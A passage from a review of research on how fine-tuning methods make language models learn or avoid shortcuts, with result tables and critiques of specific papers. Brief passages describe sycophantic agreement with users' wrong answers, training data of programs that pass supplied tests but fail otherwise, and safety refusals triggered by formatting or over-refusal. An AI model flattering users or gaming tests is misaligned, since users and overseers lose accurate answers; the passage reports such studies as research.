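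The training format partly caused this. Some models' standard format puts an empty reasoning block before each answer, so the model lowers its loss by learning to produce empty blocks. Leaving the block out does not reliably preserve reasoning. It did so for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, but for Llama-R1-8B, valid reasoning on chemistry questions fell to 0%, compared with 71% when the training data included the block.

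Keeping the empty block but excluding it from the loss worked better. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B then continued to reason on mathematics and programming problems, and reasoned more often on chemistry problems. Adding reasoning written by GPT-5-mini to the training data also worked for these two models, but not for Olmo-3-7B, whose share of valid reasoning on GSM8K fell to 22%.

### Gains limited to familiar patterns

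Fine-tuning can also improve a model only on examples where a shortcut works. In natural language inference, the task behind the HANS test, a model judges whether one sentence implies another, as "X whispered to Y" implies "X talked to Y". The implied sentence often uses a more general verb. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) found that general verbs were about three times as frequent as the more specific verbs that imply them. A model can therefore do fairly well by checking which sentence has the more common verb.

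All four inference datasets they examined contained this pattern. It was slight in MNLI, but in Entailment Graphs the verbs in implied sentences were almost six times as common as those in the premises. Entailment Graphs uses inferences that are logically valid but contrary to fact, which makes a model's knowledge of the world less useful as a shortcut, but a model could still use the frequency pattern.

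Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on Entailment Graphs and tested them on a separate dataset, which they split according to whether the frequency rule gives the right answer. The scores are areas under a curve, which summarise performance at different confidence thresholds:

| Model | Rule right: before | Rule right: after | Rule wrong: before | Rule wrong: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
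| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

The three smaller models improved by 7 to 18 points where the rule works and changed by less than 3 points where it fails. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning increased the models' reliance on frequency and reduced their ability to make inferences that go against it. The scores are good evidence for the first conclusion but not for the second, since performance stayed about the same where the rule fails. An ordinary test that mixed both kinds of case would have made this look like a general improvement.

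Inferring causes from correlations is a stricter test of reasoning because it follows formal rules. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a dataset of more than 200,000 questions that test this skill. Each question lists the correlations among two to six variables, states that there are no others, and proposes a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal arrangement that fits the correlations.

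For example, suppose A and B are independent but both correlate with C. Then A and B must both cause C, because any other arrangement would make A and B correlate with each other. If A and B do correlate, several arrangements are possible, and it no longer follows that A causes C.

The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of valid claims a model finds with how often it is right when it calls a claim valid. Random guessing scored 20.4, and none of the 17 models scored above 33.4 without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the best model, a version of RoBERTa (a refinement of BERT), scored 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the causal claims and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables A, B and C as Z, Y and X, although neither change affects the logic. Renaming the variables lowered GPT-2 Large's score even more, from 94.3 to 32.0.

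The method used to generate the questions may explain why the names mattered. In the underlying causal graphs, a variable could cause only later variables. If the letters followed the same order, A could cause B but not the reverse, so a model could reject many claims by alphabetical order alone. Reversing the alphabet would then mislead it.

*Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), which also studies Corr2Cause, calls the success of fine-tuning deceptive. This is a fair description of the 94.7 score, but RoBERTa kept part of its gain. On the altered questions, it still scored well above every model that had not been fine-tuned. After the renaming, it still recognised most direct causes and mainly missed indirect ones, where A causes something else that causes B.

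Less transfers in factual recall, because learning one rare fact teaches a model little about another. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied how a preference for words that often appear together can lead a model to make mistakes, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. Neither larger models nor ordinary fine-tuning removed this bias.

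As a remedy, Kang and Choi filtered the fine-tuning data to remove facts whose subject and answer often appear together. The models then memorised the rare facts that remained in the training set, but did not get better at recalling rare facts that were absent from it.

Removing common facts may even be counterproductive. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that fine-tuning on the facts a model knew best gave better results on three benchmarks, by 4% to 7%, than fine-tuning on those it knew least. The well-known facts were also better training data for questions about other, little-known facts. This does not directly test Kang and Choi's filter, because the words in a well-known fact do not necessarily occur together often. But it suggests that training on rare facts is a poor way to teach a model to retrieve other rare facts. Zhang and colleagues had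 more success with the indirect passages they wrote about countries and their capitals, perhaps because these changed how the model stored the facts.

### Syllogisms made from nonsense words

The best example of transfer comes from syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises. For example, "All siameses are cats" and "Some felines are not cats" together imply that some felines are not siameses. The premises can take 64 combinations of forms, 37 of which have no valid conclusion. People often accept a conclusion because it is believable and find it hard to recognise when nothing follows, and language models have similar biases.

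Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, fine-tuned two models on syllogisms made from nonsense words, so that knowledge of the world could not help. They then tested the models on syllogisms about real things. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Test | Prompted to reason step by step | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
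| Valid conclusion, believable | 70.7% | 77.2% | 94.9% |
| Valid conclusion, unbelievable | 52.6% | 73.1% | 99.4% |
| Nothing follows | 0.8% | 1.4% | 97.1% |

The prompt included five examples with the same logical form as the test question. When the correct answer to the test question was "nothing follows", it was also the correct answer to all five examples, yet the model almost never gave it. Fine-tuning solved this problem and removed the model's preference for believable conclusions.

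Fine-tuning also removed a shortcut that psychologists had described in people. According to the atmosphere theory, people choose a conclusion that matches the "all", "some" or "no" in the premises. Before fine-tuning, this theory predicted 83% of Llama's mistakes on questions where no conclusion follows from the premises. Afterwards, it predicted none.

All 64 combinations had appeared in training, so the test did not require the model to learn new logic. It shows that the model could apply familiar forms to new words, including words whose meanings might have misled it. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still have used a more sophisticated kind of pattern matching.

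*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) cites this study for nearly the opposite claim, that supervised fine-tuning is prone to "reinforcing superficial correlations" instead of teaching stable logical rules. The study does not support this claim. It found that fine-tuning reduced most of the biases it measured, and it mentioned pattern matching as a possibility that its tests could not exclude.

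The result for the smaller model, Pythia 1.4B, comes closest to supporting the citation. After fine-tuning, it appeared to recognise 94% of the cases where nothing follows. But in 70% of its answers to syllogisms about real things, it said that nothing follows and also gave a conclusion. The scoring required only one correct conclusion in each answer, so the model received credit for contradictory answers. Llama never made this mistake after fine-tuning.

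Maraia and colleagues' own experiments also contradict their claim. They measured bias with a score equal to overall accuracy times (1 − g), where g is the difference in accuracy between questions where logic agrees with common belief and questions where the two conflict. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 50.8 to 98.6, so the remaining difference was at most 1.4 percentage points. It also raised Gemma 2 9B from 51.8 to 98.8 and Mistral 7B from 30.2 to 88.1. Their alternative, which adjusts a model's activations while it runs, worked about as well, averaging 97.0 across six models.

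### Why some training transferred and some did not

In theory-of-mind tasks, results depended heavily on whether the training data contained a shortcut. In the study that audited the datasets, a 7-billion-parameter model was also trained on OpenToM, which had passed the audit. Reinforcement fine-tuning with written reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a dataset of conversations, and from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM. The second gain is weak evidence of better reasoning, since simple rules can score 91% on ExploreToM. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data lowered accuracy on ToMATO to 56.8%, so removing obvious shortcuts was not enough by itself.

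Data built from meaningless symbols can still contain shortcuts. Corr2Cause and the syllogism study both avoided meaningful words, but Corr2Cause used a few letters that may have revealed the direction of cause and effect. The syllogism study drew on 4,000 nonsense words and changed the words used for each logical form on every pass through the data, so a particular word gave little clue to the answer.

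Tests further from the training data were generally harder. After fine-tuning only on syllogisms with two premises, Llama 3 8B scored 99% on nonsense syllogisms with two premises, 94% with three and 85% with four, compared with 32% on four premises without fine-tuning. Renaming the variables in Corr2Cause hurt performance more, although a person would probably consider new letters a smaller change than two extra premises. How different a test looks is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do on it.

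The evidence about model size is mixed. Fine-tuning on ExploreToM lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on Hi-ToM from 43.6% to about 34% or 35%, a slightly larger drop than for the 3-billion-parameter version. In the word-frequency study, fine-tuning widened the gap between easy and difficult cases by only 2 points for Llama 3 70B, compared with 10 points for the 8B version. But the 70B model's scores hardly changed, and its gap was already slightly larger before fine-tuning, so this is weak evidence that larger models resist shortcuts.

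A larger model helped when the training data required more than a simple rule. On OpenToM, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 6 points higher than the 3-billion-parameter version after either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement fine-tuning with written reasoning. On ExploreToM, the two sizes scored almost the same after fine-tuning, probably because the smaller model already had enough capacity to learn the shortcuts.

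## Fine-tuning losses designed to suppress a shortcut

A developer may know that a fine-tuning set contains a shortcut but have no cleaner set to use. The developer can instead change how strongly each example affects the model, or add a penalty for relying on the shortcut. The training set alone cannot show which rule is intended, so these methods need additional information, and they differ mainly in the source of that information.

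### Learning what a biased model gets wrong

An early family of methods starts with a model that can use only the shortcut. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, built two such models for natural language inference. One received only the hypothesis, so it could not compare the hypothesis with the premise. The other received only simple measures of similarity between the two, such as word overlap. They trained BERT alongside one of these biased models, which they then discarded.

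Their first method, called a product of experts, multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each answer and rescales the results to add up to one:

P(y) = B(y) × M(y) / Σₖ B(k) × M(k)

B is the biased model, M is the main model, and k indexes the possible answers. Training applies the loss to the combined prediction, so the main model learns little from examples the biased model already gets right.

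Suppose the biased model gives "implies" a probability of 90% because the words overlap, while the untrained main model gives it 50%. The combined probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. The example then pushes the main model with a strength of 0.1 if "implies" is correct and 0.9 if it is wrong, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training.

If the task had only two answers, the 2,158 MNLI pairs that fit the overlap rule would push the model towards it with a total strength of 1,079 at the start of ordinary training, and the 261 exceptions would push against it with a total strength of about 131. With the biased model, these totals would be about 216 and 235. They would nearly cancel, so training would give the main model almost no push towards the rule.

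Their second method, debiased focal loss, multiplies each example's loss by (1−b)², where b is the probability that the biased model assigns to the correct answer. In the example above, the weight is 0.01 when the overlap rule is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. With the MNLI counts, the exceptions would have about ten times the total weight of the other pairs. This could teach a model to treat overlap as evidence against entailment instead of ignoring it.

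BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 61.9% to 66.3% with the product of experts and 69.3% with the focal loss, while its MNLI accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. These are modest gains on a test where guessing scores 50%. Adding pairs that closely resembled the test to the training data had raised BERT's HANS score to roughly 100%.

The focal loss reduced ordinary test accuracy much more for InferSent, an older and weaker network. On SNLI, it raised InferSent's accuracy on hard examples from 69% to 73% but lowered its ordinary test accuracy from 84% to 74%. Accuracy should drop somewhat on a test where the shortcut works, but InferSent's drop was probably this large because the network was less able to learn a better rule.

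Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, can be used without describing the shortcut. It trains a model normally, finds the training examples that model gets wrong, and then trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. It assumes that the first model's mistakes are mostly examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Giving extra weight to the training examples that a first model gets wrong fails when that model makes almost no mistakes. Singh (2026) tested this method in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, using film reviews in which capital letters revealed the sentiment of 99% of the training examples. The first model, Llama 3.2 1B, got only 7 of 10,000 training examples wrong. Counting each of those five times added the equivalent of only 28 examples, and accuracy on normally written reviews was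 slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning (67.9% against 69.6%).

### What remains inside the model

A model can give better answers without losing its ability to detect the shortcut. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) used probes to look for biases such as word overlap in models' activations, and found them easier to extract from debiased models than from ordinary ones, possibly because a model has to recognise high overlap to correct for it. The finding shows that debiasing had not erased the information about overlap, but it does not show that the debiased models still relied on that information for their answers.

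Singh proposes a measure meant to separate harmful shortcut information from harmless information. It uses two linear probes on the same layer, one for the right answer and one for the shortcut feature. Each probe has a vector of weights, and the measure is the size of the cosine between them:

|cos(w_task, w_shortcut)|

A value of 0 means that the two directions are perpendicular, and 1 means that they lie on the same line. The hypothesis is that a shortcut influences the answer when the directions are aligned. Singh therefore added a penalty for alignment to the fine-tuning loss, with a weight of 0.1, and tested it on three shortcuts that were right for 99% of the training examples. These are the scores on test data where the shortcut no longer helped:

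| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama 3.2 1B | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capital letters | Gemma 3 1B | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Word overlap | Llama 3.2 1B | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap | Gemma 3 1B | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |
| Speaker label | Llama 3.2 1B | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker label | Gemma 3 1B | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |

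In the speaker-label test, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1" and negative ones with "Speaker 2". Probes could detect the label almost perfectly, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the sentiment direction, and the penalty did not help. Singh concludes that developers can use the measure to judge when it is worth trying to suppress a shortcut.

A shortcut with a low value can still be harmful. Llama scored 14 points lower without the speaker label than with it, almost as large a gap as the 15 points for word overlap. The value may predict whether this particular penalty will help, but three shortcuts are too few to establish that. The penalty also reduced alignment as intended, but this is weak evidence by itself, because an auxiliary loss for two-hop questions had reached zero in training without helping on new questions.

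The gains need replication. All four successful cases, across two models and two tasks, improved by exactly 10.0 points, and both speaker-label scores fell by exactly 0.2. The paper does not explain why the changes are so uniform.

### Help from outside the training set

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) keep the ordinary loss and remove the misleading words. They assume that a reasoning problem has a logical structure that determines the answer and events that are irrelevant to the answer. In a formal puzzle, any other event could replace "husbands set the alarm" without changing the logic, but the words may lead a model to guess from everyday associations.

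A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, identifies the events and replaces each with a placeholder. A program then gives each placeholder a random capital letter, and the main model learns from the rewritten problem. The random choice matters because fixed letters can become a new shortcut, as they may have done in Corr2Cause.

Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on PrOntoQA, a set of deductive reasoning problems. They tested it on problems that agreed with common sense, problems that contradicted it, and problems with nonsense words:

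| Fine-tuning | Agrees with common sense | Contradicts common sense | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems, original words, answers only | 99.8% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| 100 problems, letters, answers only | 89.0% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| 90% of the data, original words, written reasoning | 100% | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| 90% of the data, letters, written reasoning | 99.5% | 93.0% | 96.8% |

With only 100 training problems, the method lowered scores on the familiar kind of problem by nearly 11 points. With more data, this drop almost disappeared and most of the benefit remained. The results were less favourable on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect. With written reasoning, the letters raised accuracy on problems that contradicted common sense from 68.9% to 78.0% after training on 100 problems. They gave no advantage after training on 90% of the data (94.6%, against 95.7% without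 them).

GPT-4o-mini also replaced the events in the test problems, so the fine-tuned model's input never contained the misleading words. Replacing them is a reasonable way to make a system more reliable, but it does not show that the fine-tuned model has learned to ignore them. The method also requires that the events be irrelevant to the task. In a restaurant review, replacing "greasy" with a letter would remove evidence needed for the task.

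*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* instead relies on a small validation set that follows the intended rule. For each training example, the method calculates a gradient, which is the direction in which the example would change the model's parameters. It compares this with the average gradient of the validation set. The cosine between the two, A, is low if learning from the example would do little to improve performance on the trusted data. A second quantity, R, is the share of the gradient's size that comes from the final answer rather than the reasoning before it. Together they give a shortcut score:

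S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

The example's weight in training is e^(−3S). If A is −0.1 and R is 0.8, the score S is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and the weight is about 0.12. An example with a score of zero keeps its full weight.

When A is below 0.3, the method also removes the part of the example's gradient that lies along the validation gradient. This makes sense if A is negative, because that part would make the model worse on the trusted data. But if A is 0.2, it removes a part that would have helped. The paper doesn't address this problem.

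The researchers tested the method on a transformer with only 3.2 million parameters and three artificial tasks. In one task, the model had to decide whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether a is at least 5. The shortcut rule determined 70% of the training answers, while all 500 validation examples followed the intended rule. Averaged over the three tasks, accuracy on cases where the shortcut misleads was 19.4% with ordinary training, 54.6% with the best of eleven comparison methods, and 87.9% with the new method. However, in its search over settings, the paper reports 74.2% for what appears to be the same configuration of the new method, and it doesn't explain the difference.

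It is also unclear how much of the gain requires such an elaborate method, because none of the eleven alternatives simply added the 500 trusted examples to the training set. If the shortcut rule determined most of the training answers, many of those answers must have been wrong where the two rules disagreed. The experiment would then partly test learning from wrong labels, which is a different problem from learning the wrong rule from correct answers.

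### Preference training on flawed data

A different fine-tuning objective might make a model less vulnerable to shortcuts without targeting any particular one. Preference methods, for example, train the model on bad answers as well as good ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label marking each answer as good or bad.

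Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared the three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They added one of nine flaws to either 10% or 90% of the training data. For example, the preferred answers to questions about a document might all contain a date, while the rejected ones did not. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models, first with 10% flawed data and then with 90%:

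| Task and flaw | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: right answers contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: right answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: right answers come late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
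| Documents: the right answer is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

No method was best overall. The preference methods did better in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning usually did better on documents but collapsed when 90% of the training answers were "no answer". More flawed data sometimes made no difference or coincided with higher accuracy. On two of the three instruction-following tasks, most scores were close to zero, so they are weak evidence about the methods.

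Shuieh and colleagues suggest that comparing good and bad answers helps a model distinguish correct from incorrect steps in mathematics. A simpler explanation is that the preference methods changed the models less. Supervised fine-tuning used three passes through the data instead of one and a learning rate four to seven times as high. DPO scored between 28% and 31% on the document tasks whatever the flaw, as one would expect if it had left the models nearly unchanged. The paper does not report the original models' scores, which would have helped settle the question.

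### Asking for the shortcut during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the loss or the answers. Wichers and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Inoculation Prompting*. Suppose a training set contains programs that pass the supplied tests but fail on other inputs. The developer adds to each training prompt an instruction asking for that kind of program, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The aim is for the model to associate the bad behaviour with the instruction instead of learning it as a default.

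Wichers and colleagues tested this in four settings, including restaurant reviews with a spurious cue. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour without greatly reducing how well the models learned the intended skill. Instructions that produced the behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning also protected against it better.

That last result fits how a product of experts works. If the instruction already makes the model likely to give the shortcut's answer, training on the example changes the model very little. The instruction therefore serves the same purpose as the biased model, and a developer can write it in a sentence, but only if they know about the behaviour and can describe it.

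### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers across different samples or versions of a prompt, often using the model's own answers as targets. If a shortcut makes the answers unstable, this training might suppress it without anyone having to identify it.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested the idea with restaurant reviews. They first fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on reviews in which the positive ones mentioned the ambiance and the negative ones did not. The test reviews reversed this pattern. They then trained the models on their own answers to further prompts, comparing five ways of producing those answers, such as choosing the one in which the model was most confident.

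Reliance on the shortcut fell in 50% of 173 runs, the rate expected by chance, and the average change was under 4 points for every method. This is unsurprising, because a model that judges reviews by whether they mention ambiance will label new reviews the same way, so its labels contain little evidence against the shortcut.

Two other methods trained the model to respond the same way to a prompt with or without a misleading cue. One matched the model's outputs, which reduced errors by an average of 13.2 points and helped in 70% of 20 runs. The other matched its internal activations, which increased errors by 9.5 points and helped in only 30%. With so few runs, neither result was statistically significant.

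The same study shows more clearly that consistency training can strengthen a shortcut, although the researchers classify the behaviour as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. They fine-tuned models on about 20 mathematical conversations in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. Always agreeing with the user therefore worked in training but failed when users gave wrong answers. Consistency training reduced the sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs and usually made it worse. In Llama models without instruction tuning, it raised the rate of wrong agreement by 19.8 points on average, while the rate hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

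Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that varies. This fits the sycophancy result but does not obviously explain the neutral result for ambiance, because ambiance also looks like a simple and stable rule.

Training a model to respond consistently is more useful when the target answer is known to be good. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that refuse harmful requests partly because of the formatting around the user's message, or because of words such as "exploit". They added a loss that trains the model to give the same safe response when it cannot attend to the formatting. During reinforcement learning, they applied this loss only to responses that passed a safety check. They also trained the model to answer harmless requests containing the sensitive words. The combined method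 reduced the drop in safety caused by removing the formatting by up to 72%, and reduced mistaken refusals by over 58%.

### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

These methods mostly work only on shortcuts that someone has already found, which is the usual objection to them. A biased model needs a list of features to use, Singh's penalty needs examples labelled for the shortcut, and an inoculation prompt has to describe the unwanted behaviour. Even in simple logic puzzles, nobody could list every misleading feature.

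Liu and colleagues partly automated the search for sensitive words by masking each word of a request and measuring how much the probability of a refusal changed. But a word may make a refusal more likely because it reveals harmful intent, so they still had to supply harmless requests in which the same word should not matter.

Gui and Ji cite a theoretical result that reliable out-of-distribution generalisation is impossible without outside information, because the training data do not distinguish causes from spurious correlations. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* counts even perfect correlations as spurious. These are the hardest case, because a shortcut that is right for every training example leaves no exceptions for a method to give more weight. A trusted validation set can supply the missing exceptions without anyone naming the shortcut, but it cannot expose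 a shortcut that also works on the validation examples.

Suppressing one shortcut also does not reliably suppress others. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT against clues in the hypothesis, its accuracy on hard MNLI examples rose by 1.4 to 1.7 points, but its HANS score fell slightly, from 61.9% to between 60.4% and 60.6%. Training against word overlap improved the HANS score but barely helped on the hard MNLI examples. Training against both shortcuts improved both scores, so the methods can handle more than one shortcut, but only if researchers include a biased model for each.

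Broader tests were somewhat more encouraging. After training on SNLI, both methods improved accuracy by 0.2 to 3.8 points on all ten of the other datasets that did not share SNLI's main biases. However, the researchers had chosen the strength of the correction separately for each dataset, using labelled examples from it. Choosing the focal loss setting on HANS itself raised the HANS score from 69.3% to 72.0%. A developer facing an unknown shortcut would have no labelled examples for choosing these settings. In a stricter test, researchers would fix the method and its settings before someone else chose the shortcuts.

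## Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning compared

Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL) might prevent even shortcuts that nobody has identified, because it needs only a way to check answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for it over supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Other researchers have since reproduced SFT's failure to generalize, but they disagree with Chu and colleagues about its cause.

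### Changing the rules after training

Chu and colleagues used two tasks in which the prompt includes a rule that the researchers can change. In a card game, the model must combine four cards into an expression equal to 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 under the rule in the training prompts, but as 11, 12 and 13 under the rule in the test prompts. With a king, 8, 4 and 2, the training rule allows 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 24, while under the test rule one solution is 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4. Always counting a king as 10 is a shortcut, since it works for every training hand even if the model ignores the rule.

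The other task was to follow directions through a city. The model chose compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in testing.

The researchers gave Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model, some supervised fine-tuning on each task. They then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for both. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules, for whole hands of cards and for single steps of navigation:

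| Task | Starting model | More supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Changing the images instead of the rules gave the same pattern. After training on black cards, accuracy on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with supervised fine-tuning.

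The harm from supervised fine-tuning is clear, especially in navigation. The benefit of reinforcement learning is less impressive in the card game, where the model still failed on 85% of hands. This benefit also depended on a checking program that let the model revise its answers. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed card rule by 5.99 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round.

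Reinforcement learning also needed the right amount of supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Without any, the model wrote long, unstructured responses that the program could not score. After too much, the model kept applying the training rule, and reinforcement learning could not undo this.

### Why rewarding outcomes might help

Supervised fine-tuning can force a model to reproduce tokens it would rarely have written, whereas reinforcement fine-tuning uses the model's own answers. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question and gives each answer a weight:

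weight = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The right answers get a weight of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the question has no effect. Training therefore concentrates on questions the model gets right only some of the time. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, attributes part of reinforcement learning's advantage to this selection and proposes filtering the data for supervised fine-tuning to close the gap.

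A model that learns from its own answers may also need to change less. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which reinforcement learning changed models less than supervised fine-tuning did. Smaller changes could preserve useful abilities, such as reading the rule in a prompt.

However, a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on which rule produced it. In the card game, a model that counts every king as 10 gets the same reward in training as one that follows the prompt. Reinforcement learning can strengthen either habit, which would explain why it could not correct the model that had been through too much supervised fine-tuning. In the theory-of-mind experiments, reinforcement learning also taught the shortcuts in flawed data about as well as supervised fine-tuning did.

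### Fixed and varied prompts

Lin and colleagues repeated the card game with Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts renamed them, for example to A, B, C and D, and explained the new names. Early in supervised fine-tuning, the models usually followed such changes, but they soon lost this ability.

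The researchers then built a "fake" version of Sokoban, in which the prompt gave the moves new names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones, so a model that followed the prompt would fail. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen scored 98% on ordinary puzzles, 0% with renamed moves and 93% on the fake version. It could still solve the puzzles but ignored the instructions. Lin and colleagues explain that nothing in training pushes a model to use a part of the prompt that never changes.

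Their remedy was to vary that part. Each Sokoban example used four random words for the moves, and the card examples gave jacks, queens and kings several different values. They also tried training on written reasoning. The results for Qwen were:

| Fine-tuning | Sokoban, moves renamed A–D | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, all three count as 5 | Cards, 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
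| Supervised, answers only | 0% | 19% | 23% | 6% |
| Supervised, answers only, varied prompts | 92% | 9% | 71% | 7% |
| Supervised, written reasoning | 73% | 28% | 90% | 86% |
| Supervised, written reasoning, varied prompts | 97% | 40% | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement | 76% | 10% | 80% | 80% |

Varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of renamed moves. Lin and colleagues say varied prompts also resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported, but on the original card test (last column), varied prompts alone raised accuracy only from 6% to 7%. Training had not included values above 10, so the model may have read the new rule without being able to do the arithmetic. Written reasoning substantially improved accuracy on that test.

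The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair than the table suggests. The written reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The results also include no reinforcement learning run labelled as using varied prompts, and the researchers chose the best version of each model by its average score on the tests. The experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can produce a model that follows changed rules, but not that a developer could have done without reinforcement learning.

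Written reasoning also complicates the theory-of-mind results. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* compares the methods on OpenToM, which had passed the audit for shortcuts. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 89.1% after reinforcement learning with written reasoning. The whole advantage came from second-order and attitude questions, since both methods averaged 95% on first-order ones. But the supervised model had trained on answers without reasoning, and reinforcement learning without written reasoning scored only 78.7%, so the fairest available comparison favours supervised fine-tuning. The study did not test supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, which had helped so much in the card game.

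### Performance that dips and then recovers

Fine-tuning on mathematics can make a model worse at other tasks, which looks like evidence of memorisation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that this can be a temporary effect. They trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written solutions by a larger model, keeping only solutions with correct answers. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it had improved at both, and at coding:

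| Training data for Qwen3-14B | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Long reasoning, one pass | 44.3% | 42.2% | 54.3% |
| Long reasoning, eight passes | 66.0% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Same solutions, exploratory reasoning removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
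| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

When the number of training steps was fixed, repeating a small set of examples worked better than using a larger set once. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 51.7% on coding, compared with 45.4% for one pass through 20,000. The model's responses became very long early in training and shortened as its performance recovered. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model first imitated the length of the reasoning and only later learned useful habits such as checking its work.

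Recovery depended on the data and the model. Training on the human solutions, which often skipped steps, produced little or no recovery. Training on the arithmetic game Countdown improved results in competition mathematics despite the game's narrow content, so the model had probably learned something about how to search for a solution. On every test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the standard mathematics data either improved marginally or got worse.

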